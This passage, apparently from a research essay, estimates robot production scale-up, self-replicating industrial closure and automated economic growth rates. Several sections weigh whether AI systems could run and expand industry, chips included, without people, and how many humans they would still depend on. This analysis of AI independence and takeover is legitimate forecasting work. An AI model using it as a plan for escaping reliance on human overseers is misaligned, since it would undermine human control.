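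Denain and Rivière estimate the floor space needed for mass production from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory in the United States owned by Agility Robotics. The factory's target is 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will make 60 percent of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

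RoboFab actually made only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate assumes at least 12 times as many robots per square foot as the factory had achieved. Car plants support the estimate better, because they make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot and assembling a car is similar work. Finding enough floor space and workers looks feasible for an industry the size of carmaking.

### Why gears are the tightest limit

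Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are similarly abundant. But torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure forces and joint positions, would run short if production reached about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors would run short at about 4.5 million.

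Precision reducers, the compact sets of gears that slow a motor's rotation and increase its turning force, would run short first. Robots need them because an electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, while a joint such as the knee has to turn slowly and lift a heavy leg. With a ratio of 100 to 1, for example, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute would move the joint at 30 turns a minute with almost 100 times the force. The gears have to fit together within micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) to move a limb accurately.

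A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly simple design with six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints like the hips, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, enough of each for at most 500,000 humanoids. The supply of smaller strain wave reducers, used in wrists and fingers, would be enough for about a million.

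These ceilings assume that robot makers buy every reducer in the world, so in practice existing supply would be enough for fewer robots. Better hands would reduce the number further. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot. If the need for every type tripled, existing supply would be enough for only about 170,000 robots. Simple grippers avoid this increase, and they may be good enough for much warehouse and factory work.

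The limit reducers place on robot production will rise, because they are much easier to make than computer chips. Their factories don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already expanding quickly and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a sudden jump in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

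Expansion would be harder for countries that avoid Chinese suppliers. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports that the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and related parts in late July 2026. Converting a car plant quickly would help an American robot maker less if it had to wait for a local reducer industry to develop.

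### What output could reach by 2030

Putting these limits together, Denain and Rivière estimate annual production rates at the end of 2030, again assuming that the shock comes at the end of 2027:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | Over 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

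The figures for humanoids are lower than those from the wartime comparisons because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for parts, which leaves about two years of fast growth. Drone production could increase sooner, since Ukraine started with small workshops and raised its output to over 2 million a year.

All these figures assume that robots become useful enough to cause the shock. If they don't, output could be much lower. Smart Analytics Global, a research firm, forecasts 500,000 humanoids in 2030, a third of the lowest figure in the table. Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They leave out superintelligent AI and robots that help build other robots, so their estimates could be too low if either arrives early.

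### The case for a slower rollout

Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a first capable robot to a fleet of at least 100 million. He bases this on robots that have spread more slowly than people expected. His best example is Starship's wheeled delivery robot, which carries lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. Lee saw it working well at George Mason University and wrote that such robots seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. No major breakthrough seemed to be missing, so Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects some combination of reliability, the human labour needed to maintain the robots, and low profits.

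Deployment can also be delayed after the software works, as with the self-driving taxi company Waymo. A decade ago its software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. Waymo now has cars that work without drivers, but Lee expects it to need years more to build enough of them and get permission to operate them.

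Starship's lunch-delivery robots are a weak guide to what would happen after a demand shock because they earn little per trip, while Binder's robot would earn back its price in weeks. Waymo is a better comparison because replacing taxi drivers is clearly valuable, yet Waymo still took a long time. But regulators would probably be less strict about robots in a fenced-off factory than about cars on public roads.

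The two schedules are also closer than they look. If humanoid output reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the world would have built 100 million humanoids by late 2033, about six years after the shock. If output were only 2 million a year at the end of 2030, the same growth would take until early 2036 to reach 100 million. Lee starts counting earlier, from the first prototype. If making that robot cheap and reliable took another five years, the total time would fall within his range or just below it.

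Robots also wear out. If they last three years, an industry that makes 10 million a year can maintain a fleet of at most 30 million, and a fleet of 100 million needs more than 33 million new robots a year. Doubling their working life would halve the number of replacements needed. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth and falling costs are fairly predictable once they begin. His main doubt is about when a robot will be durable enough to start the process, and we can't work that out from production figures for theme-park guides.

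### A billion robots a year

Todd's estimate is far more ambitious. He argued that car companies could switch to making robots, as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War, and produce about a billion a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms at 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that capacity could go into 80-kilogram robots, factories would make about 840 million robots a year.

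Weight is probably the wrong measure for estimating how many humanoids car plants could build. Much of the work in a factory depends on how many parts workers make and fit together, and a humanoid has thousands of parts despite its low weight. Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures suggest that converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's estimate. A billion humanoids would also need about 2,000 times the current supply of the scarcest reducers. Todd said his estimates were order-of-magnitude and asked readers who knew about manufacturing to correct him.

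He also gave a slower scenario in which robot makers can't use car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles annually. Production has grown faster than that so far, but at 55,000 a year it is 14 doublings short of a billion.

### When robots would start to speed up robot production

Robotic arms already help to make robots in factories, but people do much of the remaining work. Replacing the assembly workers would not by itself raise output much. Assembling even 10 million humanoids a year would take only about 120,000 workers, and shortages of factories and reducers would limit output more. Capable robots would make more difference by working around the clock on construction sites and in the plants that make components and machine tools.

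A rough calculation suggests how many robots it would take to build ten million more in a year. If the entire $30,000 price of a robot ultimately paid for labour at $30 an hour, from mining the metal to final assembly, each robot would require 1,000 hours of work, and ten million would require 10 billion hours. A robot that worked at human speed for 20 hours a day would supply about 7,300 hours a year, so roughly 1.4 million robots could do all of the work. The number would be several times higher if the robots were slow, or if lower-paid people now do much of the work, since they put in more hours for the same money.

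On Denain and Rivière's figures, a fleet of that size could exist by around 2030 if the shock came at the end of 2027. A few hundred thousand robots could make a difference sooner if they were used where workers were scarcest. Buyers in other industries would compete for the same robots, but a manufacturer would have good reason to keep some of its own, since they would pay for themselves within weeks. People would still have to build the first factories, because the robots to do it wouldn't exist yet.

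Superintelligent AI might shorten the schedule by managing the work better. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, though he admitted to some hand-waving. Starting from today's supply of reducers, reaching that rate would take 11 doublings, or one every 33 days. Even the fastest factories take six months to build, so the AI would have to find a much quicker way to expand production or design robots that hardly need precision gears.

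## What a self-sustaining supply chain must contain

A million capable robots would still depend on people if they needed chips, bearings or lubricants that only people could make. A self-reproducing industrial system's closure is the share of the parts, materials, energy and know-how it needs that it supplies for itself. A system with 100 percent closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it doesn't need anyone outside to process them.

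Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, break closure down into several requirements. The system must be able to extract and refine every material it contains and make every part of its machines. It needs enough energy in the right form, and enough information to run every process. It must also make enough of everything, fast enough, because even a factory that makes perfect bearings will stop if it wears them out faster than it makes them. *Are self replicating machines feasible* extends the list to all the tools that make the parts.

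### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Sceptics used to argue that a machine could never reproduce itself because it would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on for ever.

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this in the years after the Second World War. He imagined a machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts and following instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it matches the instructions, and throws it back if it doesn't. When it has joined all the right parts, it copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine follows the instructions once and then copies them. Von Neumann later proved that self-reproduction was logically possible in a more abstract model, a grid of squares that each have 29 possible states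 and respond only to their neighbours.

Von Neumann's floating machine is supplied with ready-made parts, which hides most of the difficulty. He knew that a designer could make the problem trivial by choosing complicated enough parts. For example, a robot could reproduce very easily if it only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Similarly, a factory where robots build robots may have automated only the last and easiest step if its motors, gears and chips are made elsewhere.

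### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed factories that would land on the Moon and build more of themselves from lunar soil. *Self-replicating systems*, by Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, had already set out one version, in which each factory builds complete copies of itself, and a 20-year programme to develop it. The other version, by Robert Freitas, starts as a 100-ton "seed" and grows outwards. Robots would pave a circle 120 metres across with slabs of melted soil, then dig up more soil around the edge. Chemical plants would separate this soil into its elements, and other machines would turn these into parts, electronics and new machines. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. The seed would take a year to set up, then make another 100 tons of its own components each year.

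The team chose the figures of 100 tons and one year in advance, partly because rockets could plausibly carry that much. It then estimated the mass of each piece of equipment and got a total of 63 to 146 tons, which is consistent with the 100 tons. The estimates were still very rough, and the chemical plants alone could have weighed 15 to 76 tons. The team's summary table lists 3 tons for making electronics, whereas *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives 7 tons for the chip plant. Both figures are tiny by today's standards, since a single one of the most advanced lithography machines weighs more than the entire seed.

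If each copy took a year, the factory would make about 51,000 tons a year after ten working years. If new machines started work as soon as they were ready, before the rest of the copy was finished, the team's figure would rise to more than a million tons a year.

The most useful part of the study concerns the cost of the last few percent of closure. For each element, the amount of soil needed to make one kilogram of product is

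*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*),

where *O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93 percent. Consider a machine that is half iron and 1 percent copper. The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 percent iron, so the iron requires about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. But the soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so the copper requires about 750 kilograms. The factory can take both metals from the same soil, which means that copper determines the total. If the designers used aluminium wiring instead, this problem would disappear, because the soil is 6.8 percent aluminium.

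The team calculated how much soil full closure would require for three lists of ingredients:

| Ingredients | Chemical elements | Soil per kilogram of product |
|---|---|---|
| Those of US industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel resources in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Those of the lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

All three lists reach 90 percent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so the team suggested that a lunar base might do better to import the last 5 to 10 percent. Geology has concentrated many metals into ores on Earth, so the amounts here would be quite different. The comparison between the lists still matters, because an industry designed to be self-sufficient would avoid rare ingredients wherever it could and might need a much shorter supply chain than the one that serves people today.

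### Does the list of parts ever end?

Filling one gap in a supply chain can create others. A machine that makes bearings itself contains motors, cutting tools and bearings, and the factory needs machines to make those too. If each part on the list of parts the factory must make adds an average of *m* new parts, and *m* is below 1, the complete list is 1 / (1 − *m*) times as long as the original. A list of 10,000 parts grows to 20,000 if *m* is 0.5 and to 100,000 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list grows without limit.

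The list of machines needed is finite, because people and machines together already make every kind of machine in use. Freitas and Merkle treat US factories as proof that closure is possible. Some critics object that those factories depend on people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes all its own structure counts as self-replicating, whoever controls it. That is a reasonable definition for an engineer, but Cotra's test assumes the people are gone. US factories show that an industrial base can make its own materials and parts, but not that it can replace human labour and know-how.

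We also don't know how small a closed system could be. Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, begun in 1918, is sometimes an inspiration for such a system. It took in iron ore, coal and Brazilian rubber and turned out finished cars. But making every part of a car requires much less than making every part of the plant's own steel mill, railway and machine tools.

### Why 96 percent closure is not nearly enough

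Studies before NASA's concluded that factories in space could reach 90 to 96 percent closure for particular products, though these factories would not copy themselves. Engineers call the parts a factory can't make "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that the body needs but can't make.

If a base could reach 96 percent closure for its own equipment too, it would make 96 of every 100 tons it added and import the other 4, so each imported ton would support 25 tons of growth. This would be excellent for a base supplied by rocket. But if the rockets stopped, growth would stop once the base used up its stock of imported parts, however much ore and sunlight it had. The base would then shrink, because repairs need the same parts.

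Mass is also a poor measure of difficulty. The missing 4 percent would include precision instruments and, above all, microchips, since it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips. An industry could make 99.9 percent of its own mass and still be unable to build a computer, which would be a particular problem for AI systems because they run on chips.

### From the ground to a chip and a robot

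A chip starts as quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. A furnace heats the quartz with carbon to remove the oxygen, which leaves silicon about 98 or 99 percent pure. That is far too impure for chips, so chemical plants turn the silicon into a liquid, distil it repeatedly and turn it back into a solid with only about one foreign atom in a billion. Another furnace melts this solid in a crucible of very pure quartz and slowly draws out a single large crystal, which saws cut into wafers.

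At the chip plant, machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on it, etch the pattern into the surface and add new material. They repeat this for dozens of layers. The process uses extremely clean water, special gases and light-sensitive chemicals, each with its own supply chain. The most advanced lithography machines produce their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and focus it with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. These machines also contain many chips, so making new chips requires existing ones. Other machines test the finished chips, cut them apart and package them. Builders also have to put up a data centre with power and cooling.

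A robot's materials can be less pure, but it needs a wider range of them. Its frame and gears come from iron ore and bauxite, its motors need copper wire and usually magnets containing rare-earth metals, and its battery needs lithium and graphite. Seals, insulation and lubricants mostly come from oil or gas. Machine tools cut the gears to within micrometres, which wears out the tools' cutting edges. The robot also needs chips, cameras and a power supply.

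The two chains depend on each other, because robots run on chips and chip plants without human workers need robots to repair them. AI systems would inherit working mines, ships, machine tools and power lines, so they wouldn't have to start from nothing. But they would have to maintain all of these and replace each one before it wore out.

### How much of the chain runs without people

Mining has unusually good figures on automation. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including some that have the equipment to run without drivers but still use them. China had 3,843 of the trucks, up from 562 in 2024 and 2,090 in 2025, according to Mining Technology, though some of that growth may come from better counting. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*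 (2026) reports that 78 autonomous trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes at one Australian mine, though these figures come from the companies involved.

These trucks are still a small part of the industry. Driverless and remotely controlled machines together make up 4.2 percent of the world's mining trucks, underground loaders and surface drills, up from less than 1 percent in 2020 (Robarts 2025, *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*). Ten mines have 30 percent of these machines. The 4.2 percent figure overstates how far mines can do without people, because a remotely controlled loader still has an operator.

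Mines that use driverless trucks still need many workers to change tyres, repair engines, maintain the roads and handle explosives. Komatsu installed its 1,000th very large driverless truck at Barrick's Nevada mines, where former drivers move into more skilled jobs, the company's chief executive says in Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) also describes mines retraining their staff.

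For almost half a century, manufacturers have aimed to build unlit factories, where machines can work in the dark because nobody is there. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a machine shop at Ingersoll-Rand where three operators and a supervisor did work that would otherwise have taken about 30 people. The Japanese company Fanuc was planning a plant where robots would make robots with less than a tenth of the usual staff, and a Japanese government study proposed a factory that would need 10 people instead of 750. The staff reductions in these three cases range from 87 to almost 99 percent, but each case still requires some people.

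The jobs that remain for people are often simple. BMW and the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng used their humanoids to load parts into machines, which people had usually done even beside very advanced equipment. Other jobs are harder, such as finding out why a machine has stopped. A count of the people inside a factory also leaves out everyone who builds its tools, delivers its materials or visits to make repairs.

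Modern chip plants are highly automated too. Carriers on overhead rails move sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software decides where each box goes next. In his debate with Cotra, Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work and that people stay mainly to fix them, including at night, though he admits he doesn't know the industry well. Cotra would like someone to find out how much of the physical work machines do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

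Lee also wonders whether replacing the staff would be worth much, since a chip plant might not run any faster without them. Cotra replies that the main benefit would be more plants. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and projects to build plants in the United States have struggled to find enough trained workers. Machines that could staff a new plant would therefore be worth far more than the wages they saved.

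Power stations need few people from minute to minute because control systems adjust their output automatically, but people still inspect turbines, replace worn parts, bring fuel and repair lines after storms. Solar power on Earth would avoid fuel deliveries, though the panels, electronics and batteries would still wear out. NASA's team used solar cells partly because a nuclear power station would have been too heavy and too hard to copy.

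Machines have taken over much more of the operation of mines, factories, chip plants and power stations than of their repair. Repair is harder to automate because faults vary and are often hard for robots to reach or see. An industry could therefore look almost fully automated on an ordinary day and still fail within months without its maintenance crews.

### The last 1 percent

Suppose 30 million people sustain today's AI systems, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. If machines did 99 percent of their work, the remaining 1 percent would still amount to 300,000 full-time jobs.

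Lee points out that those jobs would be scattered, and his examples include logging, climbing poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. Suppose the leftover tasks were spread over 500,000 sites, and each site needed somebody on call around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour work weeks each site would need 4.2 people, or 2.1 million across all sites. Most of them would be waiting for something to go wrong. Lee doesn't settle on a number, and says it could be anything from millions to hundreds of millions.

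Earlier automation usually handled one job at a time, so it was hardly worth building for a task that comes up twice a year at a remote mine. With the general-purpose robots that Cotra expects, each site would need a robot instead of its own engineering project. At $30,000 each, one robot for every site in the example would cost $15 billion, and even ten per site would cost much less than the biggest technology companies spend on data centres in a year.

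So the number of sites matters less than whether a general robot could do the jobs at all. The evidence on that question still favours Lee, since today's robots struggle with unfamiliar tasks and tight spaces. But his argument assumes that the supply chain stays as it is. An industry that served only machines wouldn't need farms or clothing factories, and it could close mines that are hard for robots to work by switching to other materials or settling for simpler chips, as the lunar designers did.

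Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain to track how many people AI systems still need. This would be one of the best ways to test her forecast, but the answer would depend on how the researchers counted workers. Suppose a power station has 500 workers and sells 2 percent of its electricity to data centres. Researchers could count workers in proportion to sales, which would give 10 who serve AI. But the station would probably stop if the other 490 disappeared. The count could also include the people who provide the workers' food, housing and medical care.

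A proportional count would be easier, because official statistics already show what each industry buys from the others. Cotra's question, how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, requires the harder count. That count would also have to record where the people were and how long their replacements would take to train. A thousand people who follow instructions through an earpiece are much easier to replace than a thousand specialists in lithography.

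### Know-how that nobody has written down

Information closure can be harder than it looks. The NASA team estimated that a complete description of its seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone, but a description of a factory can leave out much of what its workers know. Freitas and Merkle point out that computer viruses already copy themselves without help. A virus needs no information about how to make a computer, though, because it spreads on computers that people have built and maintain.

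Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry vanishes, leaving all the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan have knowledge that isn't in the textbooks, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Other industries also depend on this kind of knowledge.

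Cotra's first reply is that AI systems would learn this know-how before the workers were gone. A company that could automate a valuable job at a chip plant would train its systems to do it by letting them practise and rewarding success. This is plausible for chip plants, where automation would be very profitable. It is less convincing for a small supplier of valves or solvents, which might supply something essential without being worth automating.

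Her second reply, which covers such cases better, is that AI systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Unlike Lee's human survivors, they could also instantly share what they learned. Physical experiments would still slow them down. A wafer can take about three months to pass through an advanced plant, so the full effect of a change at an early step may not be clear until the wafer is finished. Testing along the way and trying many changes at once would help.

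Lee expects people to recover the knowledge eventually, so his argument doesn't rule out machines doing the same. But AI systems could run out of chips first. If a fifth of their remaining chips failed each year and no new ones arrived, about 11 percent would be left after ten years. They could survive if restarting chip production took two or three years, but a restart that took several decades would probably come too late, even if they stored spares and ran fewer copies to make their chips last longer.

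### Maintaining an industry and expanding it

An industry that replaces its machines exactly as fast as they wear out can maintain itself but can't grow. If it has 1,000 machines that last ten years on average, it has to make 100 new ones a year to stay the same size. If it makes 150, it grows by 5 percent in the first year, a rate that would double its size in about 14 years.

Cotra's test requires growth, so the industry has to find new sites, open new mines and connect new power stations, as well as do its existing work faster. An industry of constant size could recover much of its metal from worn-out machines. The difference shrinks over several decades, because even an industry of constant size eventually has to rebuild its chip plants and power stations, and so needs to know how to build them.

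Incomplete closure also stops a growing industry much sooner than one that only maintains itself. Suppose an industry weighs 10,000 tons, makes 96 percent of its own mass and has 200 tons of imported parts in storage. If it only replaces 5 percent of its equipment each year, it uses 20 tons of those parts annually, so they last ten years. If it grows fast enough to double in size every year, they run out within seven months.

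## How fast a fully automated industry could double

If an industry could make everything it needed, including robots, its growth rate would depend on how long its equipment took to produce an equal amount of new equipment. Estimating that time requires looking at the whole supply network, because mines, steel mills, machine shops and power stations all supply one another. Most of the necessary data is in input-output tables, the official statistics on what industries buy from one another.

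The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. The US Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers. One entry might show how much electricity smelters buy for each dollar of aluminium they sell. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. In 1945 Leontief used his method to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that his prediction was off by only a couple of percentage points.

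### From tables to a growth rate

Suppose an economy has no foreign trade and people consume none of its output. Everything it makes then becomes an input that some industry uses up, a replacement for worn-out equipment, or new equipment. In symbols,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *K* d*x*/d*t*

- *x* lists every industry's yearly output in dollars, and d*x*/d*t* is how fast each output is rising.
- *A* is a table of inputs. Its entry for steel and cars is the value of steel that carmakers use up per dollar of cars.
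- *D* is a table of replacements. It gives the value of each good that an industry needs every year to replace worn-out capital, per dollar of its output.
- *K* is a table of capital. It gives the value of each good that an industry must have installed, as equipment or buildings, per dollar of its yearly output.

The fastest growth an economy can sustain is a steady expansion in which every industry grows at the same rate, *g*. If *v* lists the relative sizes of the industries, the balance becomes

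(*I* − *A* − *D*)*v* = *gKv*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *v* unchanged. The left side is the output that remains after inputs and replacements. The right side is the new capital that the economy needs to grow at rate *g*. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem, because *g* and *v* are both unknown and have to fit together. Only one value of *g* goes with a *v* in which every industry produces something, and that value is the von Neumann growth rate. (In matrix terms, 1/*g* is the largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A* − *D*)^−1 *K*.)

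The model is named after John von Neumann, who also studied self-reproducing machines. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes his version, in which time passes in equal steps. The problem is to find the largest ρ for which some choice of how heavily to run each production process makes the output of every good at least ρ times the input. The economy can grow if this ρ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With one-year steps, ρ equals e^*g*.

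With only one industry, each table becomes a single number. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up $0.50 of inputs, requires $1.00 of capital and wears out $0.07 of that capital. This leaves $0.43 for new capital, so *g* is 0.43 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *g*, or 1.6 years.

If the industry runs the same capital 1.5 times as hard, each dollar of output needs only $0.67 of capital. If equipment wears out with age rather than use, wear falls to $0.047 per dollar of output. The growth rate *g* rises to (1 − 0.50 − 0.047) / 0.67 = 0.68, and doubling takes about one year. If wear increases in step with use, *g* is slightly lower, about 0.65.

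In a second example economy, machines are the only capital and don't wear out. Making a dollar of machines each year uses up $0.40 of materials and requires $1.00 of installed machines. Making a dollar of materials each year uses up $0.20 of materials and requires $1.50 of installed machines. The economy therefore needs $0.50 of materials for every dollar of machines it produces. Making both requires $1.75 of installed machines, so *g* is 1 / 1.75, or 0.57. An economy that began with a larger materials industry couldn't use the surplus to grow any faster.

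### Binder's estimate

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to 398 sectors of the American economy, using data for 2017, the latest year with full tables. It is a series of blog posts and has not gone through peer review. The appendices contain the mathematics and most of the data. Binder wrote them with heavy AI assistance and calls them less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised his figures for robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

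Binder assumes that machines can do all the work, that no other technology improves and that all output goes back into production. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says that this kind of analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, since most of the doubt is about full automation, which the calculation assumes.

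To replace workers, Binder adds one sector that makes robots and another that sells computing. Companies buy robot bodies as equipment. A $30,000 body that works around the clock replaces about four employees who each cost $70,000 a year, so a company needs roughly $0.10 of robots for every dollar it used to spend each year on physical labour. The AI systems that control the robots and do the office work run in data centres, and companies buy this computing as a service.

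The price of that service depends on how much computing it takes to match a person. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second would probably match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. It can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so one server could replace about 130 people. With its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs about $425,000, or $0.05 for each dollar of yearly labour it could replace.

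Growth also depends on utilization, which is how intensively companies run their equipment. Binder considers four levels. The lowest is today's, and the next is full production within existing shifts. Emergency use means running around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance. The highest level, 168 hours a week, allows no pauses at all. These are the growth rates per year, with each row adding a cost to the rows above:

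| | Today's use | Full production | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Final doubling time | 18 months | 15 months | 14 months | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to run its equipment somewhere between the last two levels, which gives 0.59 to 0.95 a year. Robots could change tools quickly and work all night, but machines would still have to cool down and cutting tools would wear out.

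The top of the range is probably too high. For mining, Binder uses an average week of 46 hours from a survey of employers, but this measures how long each employee works. Many large mines already run day and night in shifts, so their equipment has much less spare time than a 46-hour week would imply. Assumptions about wear matter less. If capital wore out in proportion to use, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower in emergency use and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week.

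These rates are far above today's growth of a few percent a year, mainly because a much larger share of output goes into new capital. Binder points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

An economy growing at these rates would also have a different mix of industries. In Binder's results, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Robots make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent. The United States would take several years to make this shift, so the 14-month doubling time describes a later stage, not the first year after full automation.

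### Costlier robots and other countries

If a robot body cost $300,000 and replacing each worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate in emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, before accounting for depletion and construction lags. The doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 18. In a later essay, Binder calls the effect of a tenfold increase insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 40 percent in the growth rate. An economy doubling every 18 months would still be growing much faster than any in history.

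Binder's figure for the amount of computing could be wrong by more than a factor of ten, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000 and its high end is about a hundred times Binder's figure. In Binder's results, the doubling time rises by roughly 0.07 years each time robot and computing costs increase by an amount equal to their original level. If that pattern continued, a hundredfold rise in both would lead to a doubling time of nearly eight years. This is too pessimistic if only computing is expensive, but it shows how much the result depends on cheap AI labour. In a reply to a reader, Binder accepted that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, but he expected such costs to fall before long.

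The choice of country matters less. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with 45 sectors. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates measured output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look unreliable. Growth rates for the other 16 ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany, a doubling time of 1.8 years, to 0.68 in France, a doubling time of one year. The rate for the United States was 0.54, compared with 0.61 on the more detailed American tables, so the figures for the other countries may be slightly low too. The comparison leaves out China, which makes most of the world's humanoid robots.

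### The cost of waiting for factories

A factory under construction uses steel, concrete and machines that produce nothing until it opens. This delay matters little in an economy that grows by 2 percent a year. But if the economy doubles every year, a plant that opens a year from now has to serve an economy twice as large as the one that supplies its materials today.

In the one-industry example, a delay of *T* years changes the balance to *g* × e^(*gT*) = 0.43. If *T* is half a year, *g* falls from 0.43 to 0.36, and the doubling time rises from 1.6 to 1.9 years. Longer delays reduce growth further, but a given delay reduces growth less when growth is slower, so *g* never reaches zero.

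Materials usually wait for less than the whole construction period because they don't all arrive on the first day. If deliveries are spread evenly over a year, the average wait is six months. Binder assumes a six-month wait for buildings and a one-month wait for other equipment. Most factories now take one to two years to build, so his assumption requires all construction to be about as fast as today's faster projects. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut construction to between three and six months.

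Growth would still be rapid with much longer delays. With an average wait of two years for buildings (about four years of construction) and half a year for equipment, growth in emergency use would be 0.46 a year before depletion, so the economy would double every 18 months. To check whether using only two delays distorts the result, Binder gives each sector its own delay in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Growth comes out at 0.68 a year, slightly higher than the 0.63 with two delays.

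### Copper, oil and electricity

An economy that doubles its equipment also needs far more metal, and miners usually take the best ore first. Binder estimates, for example, that people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, nearly all of which is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about 800 million tonnes more. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900. When the share of copper in the ore halves, they must process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes about twice as much capital.

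| Size of economy | Copper mined in total | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 4 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | Over 5 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 |

These increases barely affect overall growth, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much capital, growth in emergency use would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780 a year.

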